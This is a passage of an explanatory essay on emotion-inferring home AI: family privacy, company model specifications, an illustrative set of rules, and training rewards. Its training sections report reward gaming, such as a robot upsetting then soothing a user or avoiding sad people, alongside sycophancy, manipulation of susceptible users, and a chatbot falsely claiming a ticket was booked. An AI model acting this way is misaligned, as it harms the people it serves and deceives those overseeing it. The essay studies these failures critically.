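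When a family member seems distressed, the system has to ask them about it privately, on their own phone rather than through the kitchen speaker. If they are afraid of the person standing next to them, asking "Do you need help?" aloud could put them in more danger.

A refusal shouldn't always be final. If Mia said she was about to kill herself and didn't want anyone to know, the system should still get help, as a therapist would. It should have told her about that limit at setup, when she could understand it calmly, and should remind her before acting if there is time.

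Choosing a contact in advance also works when the person can't answer questions, for example if Ruth is lying unconscious on the floor. It lets people use what they know about their own families. Mia might choose Ruth or an aunt over either parent, and Amara might choose a teacher.

An alert to an aunt Mia trusts is more useful than an alert to Ana that Mia prevents by saying nothing, and the aunt can tell Ana. Ana could still reasonably object that she is responsible for Mia and should hear first. A sensible compromise would let Mia choose from several adults she and her parents approved together, or a child protection service or crisis team if she said that home wasn't safe. That last option should not depend on her parents' agreement, because parents who were the danger could refuse to approve anyone else.

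The contact also needs to agree, as OpenAI requires. An aunt who turns off her phone at nine can then say so before anyone relies on her. Because friendships and marriages end, people should also be able to change their contact without the old one finding out.

Telling the person what was sent lets them respond to an alert, though it can't undo it. Mia should see the exact words, the time and the recipient. If the message said that she had discussed self-harm when she had been asking about a character in a novel, she could show Ana the conversation and clear up the misunderstanding quickly. Ana needs the time too, because without it, as in the alerts the institute received, she can't tell whether the conversation took place ten minutes ago or three days ago, and so whether to ring Mia or leave work at once.

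## Writing the behaviour down as rules

If Tom asks how Ana sounded, the speaker protects her only if it refuses every time, so its maker can't let the answer vary from one evening to the next. AI companies try to make their models act more consistently by writing behaviour specifications. These documents describe how a model should act, and the companies use them to train and judge it. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026.

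### What the three companies have written

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values. One of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That phrase could include Dana and Leo as well as whoever is speaking to the model.

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude. It wrote the document for its mainline, general-access models, so a companion robot running on a specialised model might not follow all of it.

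The table gives the main provisions on five subjects. The OpenAI column draws on revisions from 2025 and 2026, and the Anthropic column on the constitution the company published in January 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false beliefs | Always give basic safety information when a life is at risk |
| Emotional reliance | Avoid language that could isolate people or make them depend on the model | Give support, and help the person find other sources of it |
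| Minors | Follow separate principles for ages 13 to 17 | Use judgement, and don't guess someone's age from weak evidence |
| Manipulation | No targeted or large-scale manipulation | No exploiting of psychological weaknesses |
| People other than the user | Keep private facts from the wrong audience | Care about their wellbeing without having to obey them |

OpenAI describes its provisions on distress and reliance in its *Model Release Notes*. Its *Model Spec* (2025) includes the ban on manipulation among several "red-line" principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found those principles unchanged in the new version.

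OpenAI wrote its guidance on distress for users who express it. Mia, who asks about algebra in a flat voice, hasn't clearly expressed any. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that warns of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This counts against acting on a hidden guess about Mia. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, such as that they might regret an angry email, but it must leave the decision to the user.

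The rules for teenagers would help Mia more if she used her own account. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the principles for ages 13 to 17. Under them, the model should encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. According to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), OpenAI also bars the teen version of ChatGPT from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. These principles don't cover Leo, who is five. Anthropic required users of its own Claude app to be adults, so Leo would probably encounter Claude only in another company's product. In either case, a kitchen speaker would first have to guess the person's age from their voice.

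Microsoft's 37-page draft focuses instead on keeping humans in control of superintelligence, and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Both rules would be useful in a home, but they don't settle which person there should have control. If Dana tells the speaker to stop listening and Ana tells it to start again, a model that obeys both stays under human control, even though Ana has overridden Dana.

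None of these documents guarantees how a product will behave. OpenAI admits that its models in everyday use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### What rules for one user leave undecided

OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, with its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. The kitchen speaker's maker is the developer, and anyone who talks to the speaker is a user. So Ana and Mia rank equally, although Ana controls the settings. Under the 2025 text, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level if the two conflict. That works well when one person changes their mind. But if Mia asked the speaker not to mention her test, and Tom then told it to repeat everything she had said, the speaker would follow Tom's instruction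 because it came later.

Anthropic's constitution comes closer to fitting a home. It lets an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on Claude, give different users authority over different matters. The speaker's maker could put Ana in charge of purchases and Mia in charge of what the speaker does with Mia's voice. If the maker gave no such instructions, Claude would have to work out who had authority over what from what people told it, and anyone could claim to be Ana. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* includes claims of authority among the questions the constitution leaves open.

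Suppose Ana tells the speaker, "Let me know if Tom sounds annoyed tonight." Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now places more emphasis on the exposure of private information as a reason for its top-level rules, which users can't override. KIberblick describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a woman has told the model she is pregnant and it must leave this out of a draft to her colleagues. Tom's case is less clear because the speaker would be reporting its own guess rather than something he told it, and the person asking is his wife. One model might extend the example to protect him, while another might treat Ana's request as an ordinary instruction. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider Tom's interests even if he isn't the user, but he can't veto Ana's request.

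Memory raises a further problem. OpenAI tells its models to distinguish what the user said from what they inferred, and not to use context merely because it is available. They should also treat a request as a one-off unless the user makes it a lasting preference. These are good rules for Mia's phone, but on a shared speaker the model would also need to know who said each thing and who was in the room at the time.

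OpenAI also wants its models to give full and correct answers about how they use context. If Ana asked why the speaker had suggested an early night, the full answer might be that Tom had mentioned hearing her cry. An honest explanation to one family member can compromise another's privacy, a conflict that rarely arises with a single user.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as a document about character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Both companies still use both methods. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement but keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

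In its argument for judgement, Anthropic worries that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever an emotional subject comes up, even when this does the person no good, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. In a home, such a model might give Ruth a helpline number when she mentions that she misses her late husband. Families also face situations that no rule-writer foresaw, and a model that understands the purpose of a rule can handle more of them.

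The case for rules is strongest where someone is likely to argue with the model. Tom could give the speaker many reasons for wanting to know how Ana sounded, and some might be true. A model that weighed each reason would sometimes tell him, and a controlling husband would need only one reason that worked. The model would also answer on some evenings and refuse on others, and that difference alone could reveal Ana's mood.

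Rules are also easier for outsiders to understand and check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that AI needs "a clear public framework" as more people use it. Dana could read a fixed rule before she took the job, and it would be much more useful to her than a promise that the speaker would be considerate.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It thinks rules make most sense where mistakes would do serious harm, where a model's judgement may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Disclosing, storing and selling an inference all fit that description, but choosing the words of a reply to Mia generally doesn't. A maker should therefore set rules for what may be done with an inference and leave the model a good deal of freedom in how it talks.

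### A specification for the kitchen

The ten clauses below are the author's illustration, and no company uses them. The percentages in clause 3 come from the invented values for harm and benefit used earlier to compare the speaker's possible responses.

1. Each person decides what the assistant may do with their own voice and feelings. The account holder controls purchases and general settings but can't order a reading of anyone else. If two instructions conflict, the more private one applies. Otherwise whoever bought the speaker, or whoever spoke last, would decide for everyone.

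2. Emotion inference stays off in a shared room until everyone aged 13 or over who lives or works there has agreed to it. Any of them can switch it off without giving a reason. Once it is on, the assistant may use the words and tone of the person addressing it, and nobody else's, because someone it merely overhears hasn't asked for a response.

3. The assistant may soften or slow its voice if there is at least a 5% chance that the person is upset and would welcome it. It may ask a question about the task at 20%. It must never change the room, suggest contacting someone or send a message on the basis of tone alone. The maker must estimate these chances from speech in real homes, not from the model's stated confidence. Responses that do more damage when mistaken need better evidence.

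4. The assistant must not say what it thinks someone feels unless that person has named the feeling first. Other people may be listening, and the person would have to confirm or deny the guess in front of them.

5. If someone asks whether the assistant has changed its manner because of how they sound, it must answer truthfully and in full. People can't object to an influence they don't know about.

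6. The assistant must not use an inferred feeling to choose, time or word an offer, or to prolong a conversation. It must accept a goodbye. A company that profited from sadness would have a reason to prolong that too.

7. The maker must delete recordings, transcripts and inferences when a conversation ends. The assistant may keep a fact only if the person it concerns asks it to, and only in that person's own account. A later model could otherwise search old transcripts for moods that nobody was looking for at the time.

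8. The assistant must not infer the emotions of anyone under 13. From 13 to 17, it may do so only if the teenager and a parent both agree, and either can change their mind. If it can't tell whether someone is 13, it must assume they are younger. There is too little evidence about young children's voices to rely on, while a teenager is old enough to refuse.

9. The assistant must not tell anyone how another person sounded or felt, whoever asks and however harmless the answer would be. It must refuse in the same words each time. It may deliver a message that someone asks it to pass on. Anyone with a kind reason for asking can usually ask the person directly.

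10. If someone says that they intend to kill themselves or are in immediate danger, or doesn't respond after a fall, the assistant must try to get help, even if another clause would prevent it. Where it can do so safely, it must first ask the person privately whom to contact. It must not contact anyone the person has described as dangerous. Tone alone never counts as an emergency, because it is such weak evidence of one, and any legal duty to alert someone still applies.

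### The family's evening under these clauses

Suppose everyone in the house who is old enough has agreed to emotion inference, and Ana and Tom have agreed to it for Mia. At six o'clock, Mia asks for help with her algebra in a flat voice while Leo cries and Dana comforts him. Clause 2 prevents the speaker from using Leo's crying or Dana's voice. Even if the speaker labels Mia "sad", the chance that she is sad and would welcome a softer voice is below 4% under the earlier assumptions, which is less than clause 3 requires. So the speaker explains the algebra in its usual voice. If it couldn't tell whether she was 14 or 12, clause 8 would lead to the same result.

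Ten minutes later, Mia says, "I'm never going to get this." Her words are much better evidence than her tone, and the speaker offers an easier example without telling her she sounds frustrated. She mentions that she failed a test last week and feels awful about it. Since she has named the feeling herself, the speaker can respond to it. When she finishes, the maker deletes the conversation.

Ana comes home at seven and asks whether Mia was upset. "I don't report how people feel," the speaker replies. Ana points out that she is the account holder, but it gives the same answer. She then asks whether Mia finished her homework. Homework isn't a feeling, so clause 9 doesn't apply, but the speaker still can't help because the conversation no longer exists. Ana may find this irritating, and it is a drawback of clause 7.

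At eight o'clock, Ana asks the speaker to tell her if Tom sounds annoyed. Clauses 1 and 9 rule this out. She is about to have dinner with him and can find out for herself.

Ruth is alone in the kitchen at nine and tells the smart speaker that she misses her husband. It can talk about him and about grief, and it can suggest that she ring a friend, because clause 3 bars such suggestions only when they are based on tone of voice. It must not use her sadness as a reason to offer her ice cream. When she says goodnight, it should say goodnight without prolonging the conversation.

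If Ruth said instead that she wanted to be with her husband again, the clauses would give less guidance. She might be thinking about suicide, or she might be expressing a religious hope she has held for years. Clause 10 refers to an intention to kill oneself, and no list could include every way of expressing one. The speaker would have to use judgement, and would probably do best to ask her directly, while she was alone, whether she was thinking of ending her life.

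### Two cases that need a revision

That evening was a fairly easy test of the ten clauses. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the decision is hard. The clauses have at least two serious faults that appear only in harder cases.

The first conflict arises on an evening when the speaker has good enough evidence to soften its voice. Mia notices and asks, "Why are you talking to me like that?" Dana and Leo are listening. Clause 5 requires a full answer, which would be "Because you sounded sad", but clause 4 forbids the speaker to give it. Declining to answer would be no better, because Dana would infer from "I'd rather not say" that there is something to hide. OpenAI's models could face the same conflict on a shared device if fully explaining how they used context would reveal that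 context to the wrong audience.

Clause 5 could instead read:

*If someone asks about its manner, the assistant must give everyone the same first answer: it may adjust how it speaks to how people sound, it can be wrong, and it can stop. It must then offer to explain what it did this time, and explain only if the person accepts.*

Clause 4 would need a matching exception for someone who asks to hear the guess. Mia could then say no, or tell the speaker to stop. Dana would learn nothing from the first answer, because the speaker would have given it even if Mia had sounded cheerful.

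The revision works less well for a speech model that adapts to tone without producing a label, such as Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic. The model may have no reliable way to find out why its voice softened, so a confident explanation could be made up. OpenAI tells its models not to claim to have stored or deleted something unless they know that they have. A similar rule here would have the speaker tell Mia that it doesn't know.

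In the second case, Dana takes out the rubbish and the door locks behind her. Leo is alone in the kitchen, crying. Clause 2 prevents the speaker from using his voice because he isn't talking to it, and clause 8 prevents it from inferring his emotions because he is five. Clause 10 doesn't help, since he hasn't fallen or said that he is in danger. The speaker therefore does nothing, although any adult who heard him would go to him.

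The solution is to treat prolonged crying as an alarm, much like the sound of a smoke detector, which requires no theory about what Leo feels. Clause 10 could gain a paragraph that overrides clauses 2 and 8:

*If the assistant detects a child crying for two minutes and no other voice nearby, it must announce through every speaker in the home that a child is crying. If no adult responds within another two minutes, it must message the adults responsible for the child. It must keep no record of the crying or the response.*

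Both time limits are guesses that a maker would need to test. Cry detectors make many mistakes in real homes, but an unnecessary announcement does little harm. Announcing before messaging Ana also protects Dana. Usually Dana would be upstairs or in the bathroom and would come down, and Ana would never hear about it. If the speaker messaged Ana at once, it would report each of Dana's absences to her employer, which is close to what the domestic workers interviewed in the UK feared.

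However, the new paragraph weakens clause 2 because the speaker now has to monitor the kitchen for crying all day, even when nobody has addressed it. The maker could limit the intrusion by detecting crying on the device itself and immediately discarding every other sound, but Dana would still be working beside a microphone that is always on.

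## Training a model to respond well

The speaker's maker could put its rules in the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This is easy but unreliable. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a prompt that asked for warmth on emotional subjects and directness on factual ones. On mental-health questions, it scored 3.35 for empathy, lower than the 3.67 it scored when the prompt ruled out emotional language. The first prompt also warned against "unnecessary warmth", and the model apparently followed that warning even where warmth was necessary. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same prompt raised the score slightly. Both are small, older models, but a maker that wants dependable behaviour usually has to train for it.

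### Four ways to teach a rule

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, they have the model answer prompts, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward.

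Example dialogues are the most direct method. Writers could compose scenes in which Tom asks how Ana sounded and the speaker refuses to say, in the same words each time. It doesn't take many examples to change a model's manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made five models noticeably warmer with 1,617 rewritten conversations. Recordings from real kitchens would be more lifelike, but they would include people like Dana who never agreed to take part, and a maker that deletes conversations wouldn't have them. Invented scenes avoid these problems, but if every flat voice in them belongs to a sad child, the model will learn that a flat voice means sadness.

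With preference ratings, people compare two replies to the same message. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. In a home, the result depends on who does the rating. Ana might prefer a reply that tells her about Mia's bad day, but Mia would not. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) trains separate empathy raters for different kinds of task, using participants' own scores. A maker could likewise train separate raters for homework and grief, but it would also need ratings from children, grandparents and employees, not only account holders.

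A model can also grade answers against the written rules. This needs no family data, and it works well for anything that can be checked in a transcript, such as whether the speaker told Tom anything about Ana's mood. It works less well for tone, because a grader that reads only the transcript can't tell whether the voice softened.

In the fourth method, a language model plays the user for a whole conversation, so that the model in training can learn from the consequences of its replies. The simulated user is hard to make realistic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares several ways to train such simulators, including one that rewards them for making the same points as the real user did. Calculating that reward requires the real user's past conversations, which a careful maker of home devices would not keep.

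Most simulators also model one person at a time. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) comes closer to a family by simulating students who chat, quarrel, make up and sometimes consult a chatbot, so the researchers can follow how its advice affects the whole group. A household version could have a simulated Tom overhear what the speaker tells a simulated Mia. But the students treat one another according to fixed rules, and the designers of a household version would have to guess the rules for a family. A model trained this way could learn to respond very well to the simulated family and still respond badly to Ana's.

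### Why mood makes a dangerous reward

A maker that wants people to feel better might reward the model whenever their mood improves. Suppose a companion robot rates Ruth's mood from 0 to 10 and gets a point of reward for each point her mood rises, with no penalty when it falls. The robot could upset her, taking her from 6 to 4, then soothe her back to 6 and earn two points, and it could repeat this all evening. This behavior can develop without anyone intending it, because training reinforces any habit that happens to cause more dips and recoveries.

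The obvious repair is to subtract the falls. If Ruth's mood starts at m₀ and ends at mₙ, the total reward is then

(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) = mₙ − m₀

The ratings in between cancel out, so upsetting her and then soothing her earns −2 + 2 = 0. A third option is to reward only the final rating. The table compares the three rules.

| What happens | Only improvements count | Falls count too | Only the final rating counts |
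|---|---|---|---|
| The robot upsets Ruth, then soothes her (6 → 4 → 6) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| It leaves her cheerful mood alone (6 → 6) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| It comforts her when she is grieving (2 → 4) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| She sounds better but feels the same (rating 4 → 6) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Rewarding the final rating gives the robot more for doing nothing with a cheerful person than for comforting a grieving one. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, objects to absolute scores for the same reason and instead rewards each reply for how much it reduces the simulated user's unmet needs.

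A robot that can influence who talks to it can also raise its score by avoiding sad people. If Tom's mood rating is usually 8 at the end of a conversation and Ruth's is 4, the average is 6. If Ruth finds the robot's answers curt and stops talking to it, the average rises to 8, although nobody feels any better. Scoring changes in mood instead of final ratings doesn't remove this incentive. If Ruth's mood drops by a point every evening whatever the robot does, each evening conversation lowers its score by a point, so it scores higher by saying goodnight early.

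The last row of the table describes the most serious problem for a device that infers mood from a voice. The robot is rewarded when Ruth sounds better, and it can make her sound better in easier ways than by helping her. It could steer her towards subjects she discusses brightly out of politeness, or ask questions she can answer in one word, so that it has little tone to analyse. Ruth might also put on a cheerful voice to avoid another breathing exercise, and the robot would be rewarded for teaching her to do so.

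Even if the robot read Ruth's feelings perfectly during conversations, it would miss changes between them. Suppose she rings her friends less because she has the robot, so her mood starts each evening at 4 instead of 6. The robot lifts it to 6 and earns two points, but by the next evening it is back at 4. Her mood now falls when nobody is measuring it, so the original cycle of fall and recovery is rewarded again, this time spread over a day. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns more generally that robots can steer people by presenting information selectively if their models of a user give too much weight to comfort, agreement or engagement, and that feedback loops make this worse.

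### Rewards from simulated feelings

Researchers use mood as a reward, mostly with simulated people, whose feelings are numbers that a program produces. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios such as exam stress and family conflict. Another language model played a user with a personality, a goal and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each of Qwen's replies. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, and the reward was the final score divided by 100.

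On a test with the same kind of simulated user, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 that Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored. The share of conversations that ended with the user close to despair, at a score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score barely changed. In casual conversation it improved less, from 37.8 to 62.1, while Gemini scored 83.3.

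Praise and expressions of empathy became much more frequent during training, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. It could equally be a move towards flattery, because the reward can rise either when a user feels understood or when a user enjoys being praised. They call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator calculates each emotional change in explicit steps, but the calculation doesn't include any real person's feelings. They also instructed the model during training that its goal was to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, but Mia has neither aim when she asks a speaker for help with algebra.

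When Wang and colleagues trained the model with a more reserved and demanding simulated user, it did worse than the model trained with an easier one, even in tests with the more demanding type of user (44.7 compared with 59.6). They suggest that a reserved user gives the model too little feedback to learn from. If so, this kind of training would work best for family members who already say what they feel, and less well for a girl who keeps her moods to herself.

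A 2026 successor addresses some of these weaknesses. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, wrote 2,222 scenarios, of which 213 were for testing, and tracked both how upset the simulated user was and how willing they were to engage with the model. During training, each reply earns

½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in willingness to engage ÷ 100)

A reply that makes the user 20 points angrier scores −0.1, and one that then calms them by the same amount scores 0.1, so the two cancel out. These scores only divide credit among the replies in a conversation, and a separate score for the user's final state rates the conversation as a whole. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from −22.4 to 22.4, where zero means that the user felt the same at the end as at the start. With a simulator that was not used in training, the model averaged 16.6.

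The results for models without special training are more useful for domestic AI. In one group of scenarios, the user pressures the model, which has to keep a boundary while staying warm. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored below zero in these scenarios, although most did well at comforting people. The specially trained model scored 0.2.

Tom's question about how Ana sounded is a case of this kind. If a refusal made him 20 points angrier and 10 points less willing to talk to the speaker, it would score −0.15. Telling him would probably please him, and the formula doesn't account for whether the model kept its boundary. A maker that used such a reward would have to cancel it whenever the model broke a rule on disclosure, because if a breach only subtracted points, Tom's reaction could offset them if he were pleased enough.

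Other developers reward conversational style as well as mood. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a score for empathy with one for a captivating, human-like style. Rewarding a captivating style is a poor fit for a domestic device, which should let people end a conversation when they want to.

Wang and colleagues tested their model on mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not on honesty. Shi and colleagues trained a model from the same family with a reward centred on empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20% and its recall of facts from 35% to 29%. This was a single training run with a different reward, so it doesn't prove that every emotional reward has the same effect, but it is a reason to add tests of honesty and factual recall.

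### Rewards from users' approval

People give a thumbs-up deliberately, so it seems safer to train on than an inferred mood. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on this kind of feedback. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, talk to simulated users in four settings. After each round, they trained it on the conversations that users had rated especially well or badly.

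In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it well if it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds. In another, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error.

Real users would rarely all reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also tested the therapist with only 2% of its users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. After training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. A family speaker would have more information than a short description, because it could learn from months of conversation which member of the household is easiest to please.

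The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, in one version by checking them against written principles, and this often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip, which the filtering model was less likely to catch. A speaker trained not to tell Ana that Mia was sad might similarly start suggesting that Ana spend time with her daughter tonight.

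These results all come from simulated users and small models. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of people are exploitable. That is plausible, but their experiments can't establish how often it would happen.

A milder version soon occurred in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model's memory of users sometimes made the effect worse.

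Before release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test results were good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and to the model's instructions. The later, fuller account added that behaviour problems could now block a launch.

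More recent evidence suggests that the weakness lies in the ratings themselves, not in one company's mistake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values, such as when Claude declared a partner "toxic" or scripted a whole romantic exchange. Severe cases of the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were higher in conversations about relationships. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

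Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher and didn't reliably discourage such replies. The researchers observed conversations but didn't test the effect of training on them, and the people who leave ratings may be unusual. But they found that some real users approve of replies that may be bad for them, a condition Williams and colleagues had to simulate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

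### Whether warmth costs accuracy

A maker could train the model on warm example dialogues instead of rewarding it based on mood or approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that this can make models less accurate (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*). They rewrote the replies in real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, trained five models on the rewritten replies, and asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

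The warm models' error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', which is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. So if Mia said she felt stupid and was sure that −3 squared was −9, a warm assistant might be more inclined to agree with her instead of correcting her.

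To test whether any extra training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13.

Shi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2026. They trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on a larger set of similar conversations. One version of the training data kept the original replies, and another used warm ones. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies and rose to 41% with the warm ones. DeepSeek's score fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. The researchers attribute the drops to the mismatch between chatty training conversations and short factual tests, and say that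 warmth is not the root cause.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The cold training that did little harm involved models of 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues used only small ones, which may lose abilities more easily whatever the tone. Their results also suggest that tone matters for honesty. They trained models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests better, using either a uniformly warm tone or one that varied: direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm version scored lower than the varied one in all three model families (27% against 42% for Llama, for example).

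Varying the tone is therefore the better choice for a kitchen, where people talk to the same smart speaker about algebra, medicines and grief. The varied training didn't eliminate flattery, though: Llama resisted agreeing with the user in only 9.6% of cases afterwards, up from 3.7%.

A model can also overreact to emotion. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes gave details of crisis services instead of answering. Adding such remarks to mathematics questions raised its score by 11 points. A maker would have to test each kind of question with and without the emotion, since the effect on one kind doesn't predict the effect on another.

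### Training a model to hold back

A domestic AI should often do nothing, and ordinary training provides few examples of that. The first step is to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. Developers can penalise the model by the squared difference between the probability it states and the outcome, which is 1 if the person was sad and 0 if not. The average penalty is lowest when the model states the true rate. Suppose 7% of a system's "sad" labels are right, as in the earlier calculation. If it states 7% each time, its average penalty is about 0.07. If it states 82%, Gemini's average confidence in Dietrich's test, the penalty is about 0.63.

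A model's predictions about emotion have to be scored against people's own reports of how they felt. If they are scored against listeners' guesses, the model will become well calibrated about those guesses instead. Collecting the reports means paying volunteers to say how they felt, perhaps a few times a day, and some will not want to tell a company. A speech model that never produces an emotion label can't be scored this way, so its maker can only score its behavior.

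The next step is to score responses so that staying silent can beat asking a question. If silence scores zero and an unwelcome question loses points, the model gains from asking only above the earlier threshold of 20%. If raters reward only visible empathy, the model will always ask. Refusals are valuable training data. For instance, each offer that people didn't take up in Khan and colleagues' study is an example of when to stay quiet or phrase the offer differently.

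A developer could use matched recordings to train the model not to react to overheard emotion. One recording would contain only Mia's question, and others would add Leo crying, Dana sounding irritated, or a radio. The target reply would be the same for every recording, and the developer would reduce the model's reward for any difference in words or voice that wasn't needed to make the reply audible.

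Too much of this training would produce a speaker that ignores everything. The examples therefore need to include pairs of similar situations that call for different responses. In one pair, Leo cries while Dana comforts him, or cries with no adult in the room. In another, Mia sounds flat, or says that she failed a test and feels awful. Without such pairs, the model may learn that silence is always safe, which is as crude a rule as always offering sympathy.

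### Who should judge the replies

If neither mood nor a quick thumbs-up is a safe reward, training needs another way to judge replies. One possibility is to ask the person later. *RLHS* (2025) had evaluators judge a model's advice after seeing its simulated consequences. In three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than training on immediate reactions, and satisfaction stayed high. The consequences in such tasks are fairly easy to simulate, but it is much harder to simulate whether a gentle conversation in March would leave Ruth less lonely in June.

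Collecting ratings after a real delay is better than simulating the delay, but slower. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which researchers turn a model's relationship-seeking behaviour up or down by degrees and follow its users over time in randomised trials. A maker could do the same with paid volunteer families. In Ana's kitchen, deleting conversations would make delayed ratings difficult, because Mia can't judge a conversation a week later if it's gone and she has forgotten it. She could save a particular exchange in her own account, but then the ratings would come only from conversations that people thought worth saving.

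It makes more sense to leave conversation length out of the reward and penalise specific acts, such as any attempt to keep someone talking after they have said goodbye. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. The correlation doesn't prove that romance prolonged them, but it shows how a reward for length could favour the wrong kind of conversation. A penalty for length would be almost as bad, because it would give the robot a reason to cut Ruth short when she wanted to talk about her husband.

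Clinicians could judge things that most users can't, such as whether the robot responded safely when Ruth said she wanted to be with her husband again. Children's advocates might notice that a kind reply to Mia also revealed her mood to everyone in the kitchen. Both groups have biases. Clinicians mostly meet people who need treatment and may favour a referral when company would be enough, and advocates may disagree about how much a parent should know. Having them compare replies instead of scoring them would help, because Shi and colleagues found that people's empathy scores varied widely, but that people tended to agree on which replies to the same question were more empathetic.

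Few clinicians or children's advocates will ever rate a model, so their ratings would hardly count if a maker averaged them with those of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with a model, but the company overruled them because users liked it. An objection from one of these experts should be able to stop a release until the maker has answered it, however many users liked the new version.

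## Auditing what the system does in real homes

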